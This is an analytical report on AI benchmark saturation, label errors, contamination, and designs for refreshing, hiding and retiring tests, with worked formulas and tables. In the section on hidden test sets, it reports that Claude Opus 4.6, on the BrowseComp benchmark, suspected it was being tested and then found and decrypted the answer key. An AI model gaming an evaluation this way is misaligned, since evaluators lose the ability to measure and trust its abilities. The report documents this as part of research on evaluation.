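Models can also use up a benchmark they have never seen, by getting better at the task. When StepBench appeared, its judge already passed 92.1% of GPT-5.6-sol's whole procedures. Whether that counts as saturation depends on the definition, and researchers use quite different ones.

### A saturation index

In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) measure how far apart the five best models' scores are. They call a benchmark stagnated rather than saturated if chance could explain the differences but the scores are still far below the ceiling.

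Their index needs the best score (s₁), the fifth-best score (s₅) and the number of items (n). It compares the gap between the two scores with the gap's standard error (SE), which is roughly how much the gap would vary by chance:

SE = √(s₁(1 − s₁)/m + s₅(1 − s₅)/m), where m = √n

R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE

index = e^(−R²)

The index is 1 when the first and fifth models tie, and it falls towards 0 as the gap grows. Akhtar and colleagues count 0.7 or more as high saturation and 0.9 or more as very high.

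Suppose a benchmark has 7,000 items, about as many as How2Bench or StepBench, and the best and fifth-best models score 92% and 88%. Then m is about 84, and:

SE = √(0.0736/84 + 0.1056/84) ≈ 0.046

R = 0.04 / 0.046 ≈ 0.86

index = e^(−0.75) ≈ 0.47

This is moderate saturation. But the square root in m is unusual, since the standard formula for sampling error divides by the full number of items. With 7,000 in place of 84, the standard error is 0.005, R is 7.9, and the index is practically zero. Whether these scores count as saturated therefore depends on which formula is used.

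Akhtar and colleagues chose the square root of the number of items because their benchmarks range from a few dozen items to several hundred thousand. Using the full number would have made the largest benchmarks look unsaturated at almost any score. One could also defend the square root as a rough allowance for errors that more items don't reduce, such as a biased judge's. But it treats a test of 7,000 items as if it had 84, which is a very large allowance.

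The formula also treats the two scores as independent. But all the models answer the same items, so an unusually hard set lowers all their scores, and the gap between two models is usually less uncertain than the formula implies.

### What the square root changes

The paper works through five benchmarks. The table gives their published index and what it becomes with the full number of items.

| Benchmark | Items | Gap between first and fifth | Index with √n | Index with n |
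|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench | 1,000 | 1.1 points | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| Math-500 | 500 | 1.0 | 0.92 | 0.14 |
| LiveCodeBench | 1,000 | 3.9 | 0.77 | below 0.01 |
| TruthfulQA | 817 | 6.7 | 0.55 | below 0.01 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 | 11.4 | 0.22 | below 0.01 |

Three of these count as highly saturated with the square root, but only LiveBench does with the full number, and it barely qualifies. When Akhtar and colleagues made this change across all 60 benchmarks in the study, only 11 stayed in the same one of their five bands. They point out that the order of the benchmarks hardly changed, with a rank correlation of 0.92. The index is therefore reasonable for telling which of two benchmarks is more saturated, but poor for counting how many are saturated.

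The bands don't fit the usual test of statistical significance either. A gap normally counts as significant at about two standard errors, which corresponds to an index of 0.02. Humanity's Last Exam has an index of 0.22, so by that test its top five models are indistinguishable, yet the paper describes it as separating models well. The paper also describes TruthfulQA's gap of 6.7 points as larger than the uncertainty, although it gives a standard error of 8.6 points.

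The formula also fails to measure how close models are to the ceiling. Akhtar and colleagues use the best observed score as a stand-in for the ceiling, so every benchmark is at its ceiling by definition. LiveBench has the highest index in the table, although its best score is only about 79%. Akhtar and colleagues describe it as stagnated but still include it in their total of saturated benchmarks.

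StepBench has the opposite problem. Its index for whole procedures is close to zero, which would place it among the least saturated benchmarks, although the best model has less than eight points left to gain. The index is this low because Rahmani and colleagues tested few leading models, and the fifth-best was Gemma 3 27B at 73.5%. The index is informative only once the results include at least five current leading models.

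### Saturation in 60 benchmarks

To choose their benchmarks, Akhtar's team read 61 reports that major AI developers published between January 2022 and November 2025. They looked for text-only tests that developers used repeatedly, and added others to cover more languages and formats. HellaSwag and MMLU are in the final set.

With the square root, 29 of the 60 benchmarks were highly saturated, and 14 of those were very highly saturated. Older benchmarks were saturated more often, at 54.5% of those more than five years old compared with 42.9% of those released in the previous two years, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. The paper still names age as one of the two most consistent predictors of saturation, based on a regression that includes many properties at once.

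A simpler reading is that benchmarks that saturate tend to do so early. If over 40% of benchmarks are saturated within two years, and only slightly more after five, then few more saturate in the later years. The study took a single snapshot instead of following each benchmark over time, so it can't confirm this.

The other consistent predictor was the number of items, with larger tests less saturated. This is partly because of how the index is calculated. If the best models score 92% and 88%, the index is 0.82 for a test with 500 items and 0.47 for one with 7,000. Larger tests are better at detecting small differences, but the index would correlate with test size even if size had no effect on how quickly models improve.

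Only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, which is too few to show whether keeping test data private helps, though the paper's abstract also suggests that it doesn't. If about half of public benchmarks are saturated and privacy halved that rate, one of the four would be saturated instead of two, a difference too small to detect with so few benchmarks.

The evidence that expert-written questions slow saturation is a little stronger. Benchmarks that use them were less saturated than crowdsourced ones of similar age, and Akhtar and colleagues mention ARC-AGI, a series of puzzle tests, as one that was not yet saturated. Models have since improved on it quickly. The best score on its second edition, ARC-AGI-2, rose from 3% for OpenAI's o3 in May 2025 to 95.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026.

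Whether models chose from a list or wrote their own answers made no clear difference to how long a benchmark lasted. This suggests that replacing multiple-choice questions with written procedures won't by itself make a how-to benchmark last longer.

Forty of the 60 benchmarks had documented faults, such as wrong answers, ambiguous questions or contamination. Those 40 averaged 51.5 months old, and the other 20 averaged 30.9. Older benchmarks may be worse, but it may also take years for anyone to look for faults. If so, nobody has yet thoroughly checked many of the 20 with no known faults.

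### Counting a benchmark as solved at 80%

In *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking*, Deveci and Ataman (2025) use a much simpler rule, counting a benchmark as saturated once any model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google has reached 80% accuracy. By this rule, 27 of the 52 benchmarks that these companies had used were saturated.

Age seems to matter much more by this rule. Of the 25 unsolved benchmarks, 15 came out in 2025, eight came out in 2024, and the other two were older video tests. Deveci and Ataman's own figures don't quite support their conclusion that models had already passed nearly all the benchmarks from before 2025. Ten of those benchmarks were unsolved and at most 27 were solved, so at least 27% were still unsolved.

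The two rules often disagree. A benchmark with scores of 92% and 88% is saturated by the 80% rule but only moderately so by the index. LiveBench, with a top score just under 80%, is unsaturated by the 80% rule but has an index of 0.99. The gap between scores matters more to someone choosing between models, because an average score of 85% is no problem if the models are ten points apart. The best score matters more for judging how much room is left for future models, but the 80% threshold is arbitrary. If a quarter of the recorded answers are wrong, even a perfect model may not reach 80%.

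Saturation also depends on how the test is scored. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 prompts that people find easy, arranged in families of four related prompts. The test looks saturated when single attempts are scored, because the five best models got 96% to 98% of them right. The same five models scored between 80.5% and 92.4% when they had to be right consistently across a whole family.

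Some of that drop is arithmetic. A model with an independent 97% chance of answering each of four prompts correctly gets all four right only 89% of the time. The stricter rule is still useful because it spreads out the scores of models that were almost tied. Requiring every answer to be right also comes closer to measuring what matters to someone who relies on a model every day.

### Tests that lasted months

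The ARC Prize Foundation launched ARC-AGI-3, the third edition of its puzzles, in March 2026. People could solve all of its environments, but the leading AI models scored under 1%. In November, the foundation verified that GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 100% on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models. On the standard setup, the same model scored 70.3%, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79%.

ARC-AGI-3 went from impossible to fully solved in eight months, but only with one setup. With the standard setup, the two best models are still almost nine points apart, and there are more than 20 points left to gain.

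Scores on the Remote Labor Index have also risen quickly. The benchmark measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a professional. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The benchmark is still far from saturated, because a 20-point gap between leading models is easy to detect and more than half of the scale is unused.

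Cybersecurity tests seem to have worn out faster. *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing the tests* (Constantin, 2026) describes how models such as Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had outgrown older tests built on scripted hacking challenges or known bugs. David Slater, a co-founder of the security firm Armadin, told the news site Axios that his company's agents beat every public cybersecurity benchmark within four weeks. By late 2025, his team considered those tests useless.

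This is weaker evidence than the two cases above, because Slater's firm sells attack testing and the article gives no scores. But the consequences are more serious. US agencies had until 1 August 2026 to set up a classified process for testing leading models, and a test that every strong model passes can't help them decide which are more dangerous.

### Humanity's Last Exam

Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) released *Humanity's Last Exam* in January 2025, when leading models already scored above 90% on MMLU. Neuroscience News' *Humanity's Last Exam* reports that nearly 1,000 experts contributed questions, each meant to have a single answer that a quick web search wouldn't reveal. The organisers accepted only questions that leading models had failed. In early tests, GPT-4o scored 2.7% and OpenAI's o1 scored 8%. The organisers fixed the final set at 2,500 questions in April 2025.

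By July 2025, the research organisation FutureHouse had used human reviewers and AI to check the chemistry and biology questions against published research. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that about 29% had wrong or misleading answers. It explains that the exam's own reviewers spent only a few minutes on each question and didn't have to check the answer fully. Choosing questions that models failed probably made this worse, as in adversarial filtering, because a good model also fails a question when the answer key is wrong.

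At first, these errors hardly affected the scores. If 29% of the questions were faulty and o1 failed all of those, its 8% would mean about 11% on the sound questions, still very low. The errors matter much more now. In November 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74.2% with tools. If the whole exam were as faulty as its chemistry and biology questions, a model that always gave the correct answer could score as little as 71%.

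The rest of the exam may have fewer errors, and a misleading question can still have a recorded answer that a good model would guess. A model with web access could also have found some of the recorded answers online. We can't tell from the 74.2% alone which of these explanations is right.

The organisers have since published corrected versions. Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* describes HLE-Rolling, which the Center for AI Safety has updated using internal checks and outside experts' comments. HLE-Rolling also replaces some easy questions with harder ones. It is meant to be ready when models reach the original's "noise ceiling", the point at which most remaining failures come from faults in the test.

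HLE-Diamond is a refined set of 1,000 questions, half on reasoning and half on knowledge. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* now includes it in the company's overall index of model ability, in place of the original exam. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 68% on it in October 2026, 15 months after FutureHouse's audit. Developers were still reporting scores on the original exam in November 2026.

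### SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench shows that a careful check before release can still miss a lot. The benchmark, released in 2023, tests whether a model can fix reported problems in 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives the problem report and the code, and its fix has to pass hidden tests taken from the change a human programmer originally made.

OpenAI found that many of these tests were unfair, so it had software engineers review 1,699 of the problems, with three working independently on each. It kept 500 and published them in August 2024 as SWE-bench Verified. Developers soon routinely reported scores on it when they announced new models.

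By early 2026, progress had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model hadn't solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each one. They found serious faults in 59.4%, or 82 problems:

| Fault | Share of the 138 | Problems |
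|---|---|---|
| The tests demand a particular way of writing the fix | 35.5% | 49 |
| The tests check for things that the report doesn't mention | 18.8% | 26 |
| Other faults | 5.1% | 7 |

One report, for example, is a request for a diagram-drawing tool to read Python's type hints. The tests require a function named `get_annotation`, but that name isn't in the report, so a correct fix fails unless the model happens to choose it. Another report describes one bug, but its tests also cover two others that the original programmer fixed at the same time.

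The 82 problems are 16.4% of the benchmark. The true share of faulty problems may be higher, because nobody audited the other 362. Since o3 solved those consistently, at least some fixes pass their tests, but incorrect fixes may pass too.

OpenAI also found contamination. It had GPT-5 question three other models about each problem, for up to 15 turns. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact details for some problems. Gemini 3 Flash did so for one problem when given only the problem's identification number.

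Unfair tests and memorized solutions make each other worse. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a setting called `edit_only` that the problem description didn't clearly ask for, and the model's reasoning included the fact that a later version of the software had introduced it. A model that has memorized the real fix can pass an unfair test that a better programmer who hasn't seen the fix would fail. Those 31 problems are worth 6.2 points, slightly more than the best score had risen in the previous six months.

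OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended that other developers do the same. It competes with those developers, so it has some interest in which tests they use. But it made this benchmark, and it published enough examples of the faults for others to judge them.

### Why strong models make errors easier to find

Three engineers checked each problem in SWE-bench Verified and still missed many faults, which are hard to spot when models are weak. A weak model that always fails the 82 faulty problems also fails many sound ones, so its failures are a poor guide to where the faults are.

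| Model's score | Problems it fails | Share of failures that are faulty problems |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 250 | 33% |
| 74.9% | about 125 | 65% |
| 80.9% | about 95 | 86% |

When a model scores 50%, most of its failures are its own mistakes, but at 80.9%, nearly every failure comes from a fault in the benchmark. The benchmark's errors are therefore easiest to find when it is almost worn out.

Models have also become useful for checking benchmarks. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes a later audit of SWE-Bench Pro, which the company had recommended as a replacement. In eight months, the best score on its 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3%. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks for closer review. AI agents then examined these in detail, and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 broken. Five engineers per task, working separately, judged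 249 broken.

OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken, nearly twice the share found in SWE-bench Verified, and has withdrawn its recommendation. Tasks that passed the first filter didn't get the closer review, so the total could be higher. The human reviewers could also see the automated analysis after forming their own view, which may have brought the two counts closer together.

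### What label errors do to the scores

Let e be the share of items with a wrong answer key or an unfair test, and let g be the chance that a perfect model passes one of them anyway. The highest score that a perfect model can expect is then:

maximum = 1 − e(1 − g)

If g is zero, the maximum is 1 − e. The table compares this limit with the best reported score on each of three benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Faulty items | Limit if g = 0 | Best score |
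|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | at least 16.4% | 83.6% | 80.9% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | about 30% | 70% | 80.3% |
| StepBench, whole procedures | 18.5% | 81.5% | 92.1% |

The best model on SWE-bench Verified seemed to have 19 points left to gain but may have had fewer than three, which would explain why progress had slowed.

On the other two benchmarks, the best model scored above the limit, so g can't be zero. On SWE-Bench Pro, it must have passed at least a third of the broken tasks. This is partly because some tests are too easy. In 4% to 9% of the tasks, depending on who did the review, the main fault was that incomplete fixes could pass. Contamination may also have helped. On StepBench, the judge is lenient enough that a slightly faulty reference often doesn't matter.

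Faulty items can also change the ranking if some models pass more of them than others. Suppose two models solve the same number of sound problems in SWE-bench Verified, but one also passes 31 faulty problems because it has memorized the original fixes, while the other passes 10. The first then leads by 21 problems, or 4.2 percentage points, without being any better at programming.

Leading models are often closer together than that, but a fault rate greater than the gap between two models shows only that errors could explain their ranking. On StepBench's ordering task, GPT-5.6-sol leads Gemini 3 Flash by 3.6 points, while people found fault with 18.5% of the edited procedures. If the two models did equally well on the sound procedures, GPT-5.6-sol would need to do about 19 points better on the faulty ones to get that lead. That is possible, since GPT-4.1, another OpenAI model, edited the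 procedures, but it would be a large difference.

### Which came first, the correction or saturation

The table compares these histories and also includes HellaSwag, the oldest benchmark that uses wikiHow text. A dash means the event hasn't happened or there is no good record of it.

| Benchmark | Release | First serious audit | Correction | Saturation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 2019 | By 2025 | GoldenSwag, 2025 | By 2025 |
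| SWE-bench | 2023 | By August 2024 | SWE-bench Verified, August 2024 | — |
| SWE-bench Verified | August 2024 | February 2026 | None; OpenAI dropped it | About February 2026 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | By February 2026 | Later in 2026 | None; OpenAI withdrew its recommendation | Probably by the time of the audit |
| Humanity's Last Exam | January 2025 | By July 2025 | Chemistry and biology subset, by July 2025; HLE-Diamond, by October 2026 | Not by November 2026 |
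| StepBench, whole procedures | October 2026 | Makers' sample of 200, at release | — | Nearly, at release |

In every case except StepBench, which is only two months old, people used the benchmark widely before anyone found out how many errors it had. SWE-bench Verified was a standard measure of progress for a year and a half before its audit. HellaSwag is an even clearer case, because an open model could already score 92% on it when Chizhov and colleagues proposed GoldenSwag. They dropped the proposal from the next version of their paper.

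Some benchmarks, though, are checked before models master them. FutureHouse audited part of Humanity's Last Exam within about six months and published a smaller, corrected set while models were still far from mastering the exam. Adopting a correction for the whole exam took longer. OpenAI corrected the original SWE-bench within about a year, and the improved version remained useful for a good while.

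Three engineers reviewed each of SWE-bench Verified's 500 problems before release, far more checking than either How2Bench or StepBench has had. The reviewers removed many bad problems but couldn't find them all, so the benchmark needed another check once models became stronger.

These benchmarks are also famous, and the table includes them because someone audited them. Less popular ones may never be audited, whether or not models have mastered them. But 31 of the 60 benchmarks that Akhtar and colleagues studied weren't highly saturated, including nearly half of those more than five years old, so many test makers have time to correct their items.

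How2Bench may be one of them. Its best published score is GPT-5's 68.0%, from February 2026. Newer models have probably scored higher, and their failures would now be a good place to start looking for faulty references.

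## Refreshing, hiding and retiring benchmarks

A benchmark is most useful while it still separates the leading models and someone has already checked its items. Suppose it separates them for L months after release, and a proper check takes up the first V of those months. Then:

checked share of its life = (L − V) / L

The checked share is zero if the check takes as long as the test lasts. Humanity's Last Exam came out in January 2025 and still separated models 22 months later. FutureHouse had audited the chemistry and biology questions after about six months, so the checked share for those questions so far is (22 − 6) / 22, or 73%. For the whole exam, the share is about 5%, because testers were using the corrected HLE-Diamond by month 21.

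The share of a benchmark's time in use that comes after a proper check depends on what counts as one. SWE-bench Verified lasted 18 months, and engineers had reviewed every problem before release, so the share was 100% if that review counts. It was zero if the only proper check was the audit that led OpenAI to drop the benchmark.

### Dated refreshes

One way to deal with contamination is to keep adding items newer than the models. *LiveBench* uses questions based on recent sources, such as mathematics competitions and news articles, and a program marks the answers without a judge model. About a sixth of the questions are replaced every month, according to *Position* (2026), a paper on claims of record scores, so the whole test turns over in about six months.

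LiveCodeBench uses problems from programming contests. According to systems-analysis.ru's *LiveCodeBench*, each problem is labeled with its contest date, so a tester can limit the test to problems published after a model's training data ends.

SWE-rebench, from the company Nebius, does something similar with bug reports and their fixes on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Its leaderboard marks a result in red if some of the tasks are older than the model. Papernotes' *SWE-rebench* reports that DeepSeek-V3 scored 39.7% on SWE-bench Verified but 21.3% on SWE-rebench. Contamination could explain much of that gap, but the newer tasks may also be harder.

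*MMBench-Live* (2026) measures this more directly for questions about images. With the PaCoST check, the average shift in confidence between original and rewritten items was only 0.006, or about 6% of a standard deviation. Editing old images to make "new" items takes fewer resources but left much larger shifts. The paper treats PaCoST as indirect evidence only.

Fresh items are scarce, though. SWE-rebench had 48 new tasks for January 2026 and 57 for February. AI-Radar's *SWE-rebench Leaderboard* describes a later batch of 110, covering March to part of May, when the maintainers replaced monthly updates with larger ones. By late June the full set held 860 tasks (Andriushchenko, 2026, *SWE-rebench leaderboard*), but most of those are no longer new to the latest models.

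With 57 tasks, a score of 60% has a 95% margin of error of about 13 points. The top 12 systems in February were within 5.7 points of each other, which is about three tasks. SWE-rebench (2026) gives Claude Opus 4.6 an error of ±0.66%, but that figure must reflect how much the score varies between repeated runs on the same tasks, not how much it would change with different tasks.

Running the models is fairly cheap. At the listed prices, five runs of all 34 systems on February's tasks would cost about $6,700. Checking the tasks is harder, and using new tasks does not reduce label errors. In February the maintainers began to supply the names and descriptions of functions that some hidden tests call, because valid solutions could otherwise fail. OpenAI found the same fault in SWE-bench Verified, where tests rejected valid solutions.

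### Refreshing a how-to benchmark

The 214 procedures that Rahmani and colleagues made from 2026 articles give a margin of 6.7 points for a model scoring 50%. For a margin of 2 points, a test maker needs:

n = 0.25 × (1.96 / 0.02)² ≈ 2,400 items

At the same yield of 2.3 procedures per article, that would take about 1,050 new articles. This estimate is a little optimistic, because methods from the same article share a topic. If they always passed or failed together, the 214 procedures would count as only 94 independent items, and the margin of error would be 10 points.

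Comparing two models on the same items takes slightly fewer items. If the models get different results on 20% of them, the margin of error on the difference between their scores is about 6 points with 214 items and 2 points with about 1,900.

A web crawl could easily supply the items. At How2Mine's overall yield, extracting 2,400 procedures would take about 6,700 new tutorial pages and cost about $39. Having people check them all at $18 each would cost about $43,000.

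New pages may also be partly written by AI. It isn't clear how common this is on wikiHow, but it would undermine a refresh, and checking the pages' dates wouldn't reveal it. If a chatbot drafted the cake-flour page, it will probably give the same steps when tested, even though it was never trained on the page. If the draft contained a mistake, the chatbot would pass by repeating it, and another model could fail despite giving the right answer. Articles from before ChatGPT's release in late 2022 mostly avoid this problem, but models are most likely to have been trained on them.

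### Comparing one version with the next

New items make it harder to compare scores over time. The table shows eight systems that SWE-rebench tested on both its January and February tasks. Most of the January scores come from a report by AI-Radar.

| System | January | February | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code (Opus 4.6) | 52.9% | 58.4% | +5.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 51.7% | 65.3% | +13.6 |
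| GPT-5.2, medium effort | 51.0% | 64.4% | +13.4 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 43.8% | 57.4% | +13.6 |
| GLM-5 | 42.1% | 62.8% | +20.7 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 40.0% | 54.4% | +14.4 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 39.6% | 54.6% | +15.0 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 37.9% | 58.5% | +20.6 |

The 15-point rise in a month doesn't measure improvement in the models, because the tasks were different and the maintainers had also removed the 80-step limit and the worked examples in the prompt. A new model that scored 58% in February might seem better than Opus 4.6 when compared with Opus 4.6's January score, although Opus 4.6 was well ahead of it on the same tasks. Claude Code also fell from first to 17th in the rankings.

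Scoring rules can change even when most of the test stays the same. In April 2026, weeks after ARC-AGI-3 came out, its makers changed the human baseline for scoring models from the second-best person on each level to the median person, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* (2026). The new baseline is easier for models to match.

School exams have the same problem, and exam boards often solve it with anchor items, which are questions that appear in both versions. Item response theory then uses the anchors to put both versions on one scale. Its simplest form gives each model an ability θ and each item a difficulty b:

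chance of a right answer = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b))

Suppose model X takes version 1 and model Y takes version 2, and both also answer 200 anchor items. For simplicity, the items within each group are equally hard.

| | Version 1 | Anchors | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 70% | 60% | 51% (predicted) |
| Model Y | 78% (predicted) | 70% | 62% |

Y is the stronger model, even though it scored 62% on version 2 and X scored 70% on version 1. θ − b equals ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the score, so on the anchors it is 0.41 for X and 0.85 for Y, a difference of 0.44. Judging by X's scores, version 1 is 0.44 easier than the anchors, and judging by Y's, version 2 is 0.36 harder. Adding 0.44 to Y's 0.85 gives 1.29, which converts to a predicted score of 78% on version 1.

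The weakness is that anchors have to stay the same, so later models are more likely to have seen them than the other items. If Y would have scored only 60% on the anchors without having seen them, it is no better than X. Someone using the calculation would then mistake Y's memory for ability and wrongly conclude that version 2 was harder than the anchors.

Anchor *models* avoid this problem. A test maker can run the same old models on every new version, and a model can't have read items written after its release. Models with downloadable weights work best, because a company can't withdraw them. SWE-rebench's eight repeated systems could have served as anchors if the maintainers had kept the rules the same. On its leaderboard, 63 of the 97 entries have no February score.

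Item response theory needs results for each item, not just total scores. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues for publishing these results, partly because they help test makers decide which items to keep or replace. Describing each model by a single ability may also be too simple. The Allen Institute for AI's BenchMIRT, summarised in SnipVote's *BenchMIRT* (2026), fits several abilities to more than 34,000 questions from 16 benchmarks. How-to tests probably need several abilities too, since Gemini 3 Flash beats GPT-5.6-sol at finding wrong steps but loses to it at writing procedures.

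### Hidden test sets

Hiding a benchmark's items should keep them out of training data for longer. Usually, the benchmark's makers keep the items private and publish only scores. *M-GATE* (2026), a benchmark for grammar and translation, has a public leaderboard and a private test set, and its makers release only examples that aren't in the test.

Companies also keep hidden tests. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) describes ten programming tasks from private code that the company licensed from other businesses. The company tested eight configurations eight times on each task, for 640 runs, and Anthropic's Fable 5.1 came first with 38.8%. Because there were only ten tasks, the margin of error on that score is about 30 points, even with the repeated runs.

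The main drawback of hiding a test is that outsiders can't look for faults in it. OpenAI could audit SWE-Bench Pro because the tasks it examined were public. If a hidden test had as many faults, only its holders could find out, and they may have little reason to announce it.

As a compromise, Pigott (2026) released 24 of the 100 programming tasks in *ExpertCrowd-SWE*, with their graders and results, and kept the other 76 hidden. If the 24 were chosen at random and outsiders found no faults in them, they could be fairly confident that no more than about ten of the 100 were faulty. They could also watch for models that improve on the public tasks but not on the hidden ones, which would suggest contamination.

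Hidden test questions can still leak. To test a commercial model, the tester usually has to send every question to the company that runs it, which gives the model's developers access to questions hidden from everyone else. One proposed remedy is for these companies to promise not to train on test questions, but outsiders can't easily verify this.

Encrypting the answers isn't always enough. BrowseComp tests how well agents search the web for hard-to-find facts. After hundreds of failed searches on one question, Claude Opus 4.6 considered whether it was taking a benchmark, then found and decrypted the answers to all 1,266 questions, according to *大模型的进步，为什么越来越难衡量了？* (2026), an article from the Chinese news site Huxiu (虎嗅网).

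The situation is more awkward when an AI company pays for the test. The best-known case is FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems that the research group Epoch AI made with OpenAI's funding. OpenAI had access to most of the problems and solutions, and many people learned of this only after OpenAI had announced a high score. Epoch AI withheld some problems from OpenAI to test for an unfair advantage.

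A developer can benefit from seeing a test, or even just its models' scores, without training on the test. Suppose a developer has ten versions of a model, all with a true score of 50%, and runs each on 200 hidden items. If chance affects each version independently, the best one will score about 55% on average. The developer can then release that version and report its score. Limiting how often developers can submit models would reduce this effect.

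Holders could also publish more about a hidden test without giving away its items. In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, Ganhotra (2026) argues that every leaderboard needs an audit trail with the results of audits and leakage checks, any requirements the tests assume, and a second score on a cleaner subset. An outside auditor who had signed a confidentiality agreement could supply most of this.

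Hiding and refreshing can also be combined. *EsoLang-Bench* (2026), which tests models on obscure programming languages, sets out a plan to add at least 40 new private problems every six months and rerun every model on the old and new problems together. Forty problems alone would give a margin of error of about 15 points, which the larger set reduces.

### Starting near zero

Test makers can also try to make a benchmark last by starting with very hard items. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (El Filali and Bedar, 2026) cites Ofir Press, a co-creator of SWE-bench, who recommends that leading models score between 0.1% and 10% at launch and considers a benchmark already dead if the best model starts at 80%. By that standard, StepBench's whole-procedure task was already too easy at launch, and How2Bench, where GPT-5 started at 68.0%, was close to the limit.

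But a test that every model fails doesn't separate models either. If two models score 2% and 4% on 500 items, the gap isn't quite statistically significant. Press even suggests questions so hard that models would still score zero after improving threefold. Such a test postpones L more than it extends it. The delay gives people time to check the items before anyone needs the scores, though they have to do it without strong models to help find likely faults.

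ExpertCrowd-SWE shows that a test can be useful even if models' first scores on it are well above zero. Pigott chose its final tasks because they were difficult for leading models, but Claude Opus 5.5 still scored 67.3% and GPT-6 Astra 63.7%. Although those two were statistically tied, the weakest models scored only 32% to 34%, so the test clearly separates strong models from weak ones. The scores are high partly because the graders give partial credit; on 80 of the 100 tasks, no model earned full marks in all five runs.

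There are also fewer people who can check harder items. In September 2026, 25 mathematicians who had won the Fields Medal signed an open letter against using unsolved problems as AI benchmarks. Such problems have no answer key, so mathematicians have to check each proposed solution, and the Huxiu article reports the signatories' concern that good problems are a nonrenewable resource. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) makes the related point that much of the information left in older tests comes from a few items that are still hard and that models haven't seen.

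In *LiveClin* (2026), a regularly updated medical benchmark, people working with AI wrote harder questions at a lower cost than people working alone. Checking questions may be harder to speed up.

Harder items in a how-to benchmark would mostly cover specialised trades or longer procedures. Someone checking a lathe procedure has to know how to use a lathe, and a hard item may be hard only because its reference is strange. A how-to benchmark could copy a safeguard from Pigott's tasks. Before release, he confirmed that each grader gave full marks to the reference solution and none to untouched code. For nearly half of the tasks, the grader also had to correctly classify alternative, lazy and deliberately misleading solutions.

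A cake-flour item could similarly come with three control answers. The judge should pass the reference and the method that starts with cornstarch in the cup, and it should fail a recipe without cornstarch. These controls would catch a judge that was too strict or too lenient on that item, but they wouldn't show that two tablespoons is the right amount.

### When to retire a benchmark

Someone also has to decide when to stop using a test. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Health Index*, propose a score from 0 to 1, based on results that developers published for 117 models between 2025 and April 2026:

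index = 0.326 × separation + 0.357 × headroom + 0.316 × adoption

- **Separation** combines the spread between high and low scores with the share of model pairs whose scores clearly differ.
- **Headroom** is mostly 1 minus the models' average score, with more weight on stronger models. A fifth of it comes from projecting the trend in scores 30 days ahead.
- **Adoption** is higher when more of the capable models have a published score on the test.

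| Benchmark | Separation | Headroom | Adoption | Index | Rank of 158 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.77 | 0.68 | 1 |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.46 | 0.17 | 0.57 | 0.39 | 57 |
| MMLU | 0.32 | 0.12 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 126 |
| HellaSwag | 0.44 | 0.08 | 0.13 | 0.21 | 142 |

Zhu and colleagues compared seven tests that many researchers consider worn out with five that leading developers still use. The first group averaged 0.225 and the second 0.605. Any cut-off between about 0.28 and 0.58 would separate the two groups, but MMLU-Pro falls within that range, so whether it stays would depend on the cut-off chosen.

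Humanity's Last Exam comes first even though many of its chemistry and biology answers are wrong. The index doesn't measure label errors, and they can even raise it. If 30% of a test's items are impossible to pass, its headroom can't fall much below 0.3, however good the models get.

The measure of separation is also a problem because it counts two scores as different if they are more than 2% of the observed range apart, whether or not chance could explain the gap. If four models score 95.0%, 95.1%, 95.3% and 95.6%, every pair counts as different. The spread in scores partly corrects for this.

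Averaging also hides saturation among the best models. StepBench's whole-procedure scores average 67%, so its headroom would be roughly 0.33, even though the best model has less than eight points left to gain.

A better trigger for retiring a how-to benchmark would compare the points left to gain with the estimated share of faulty items. StepBench's whole-procedure task has 7.9 points left and a fault rate of about 18.5%, so it would already be retired as a way to rank leading models. Its ordering task, with 37 points left, would stay. The comparison is rough because many faulty references do little harm to whole-procedure scores. Test makers should set the trigger before release, so that nobody can retire a test because their own model does badly on it.

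A retired benchmark can still be useful. Zhu and colleagues suggest keeping worn-out tests as basic checks. El Filali and Bedar give the example of a small model that drops 20 points on MMLU after a change to its training data. The developer can tell from the drop that something broke, even though MMLU no longer separates the best models.

### The remedies compared

The table applies the checked-life formula to a how-to benchmark with 2,400 items. If three people each spend 13 minutes reading every item, checking takes 1,560 hours, or about a month for ten trained people. The values of L are assumptions, as are the longer checking time and doubled price for specialists.

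| Design | L (months) | V (months) | Checked share | Cost of checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public and fixed | 12 | 1 | 92% | $43,000 once |
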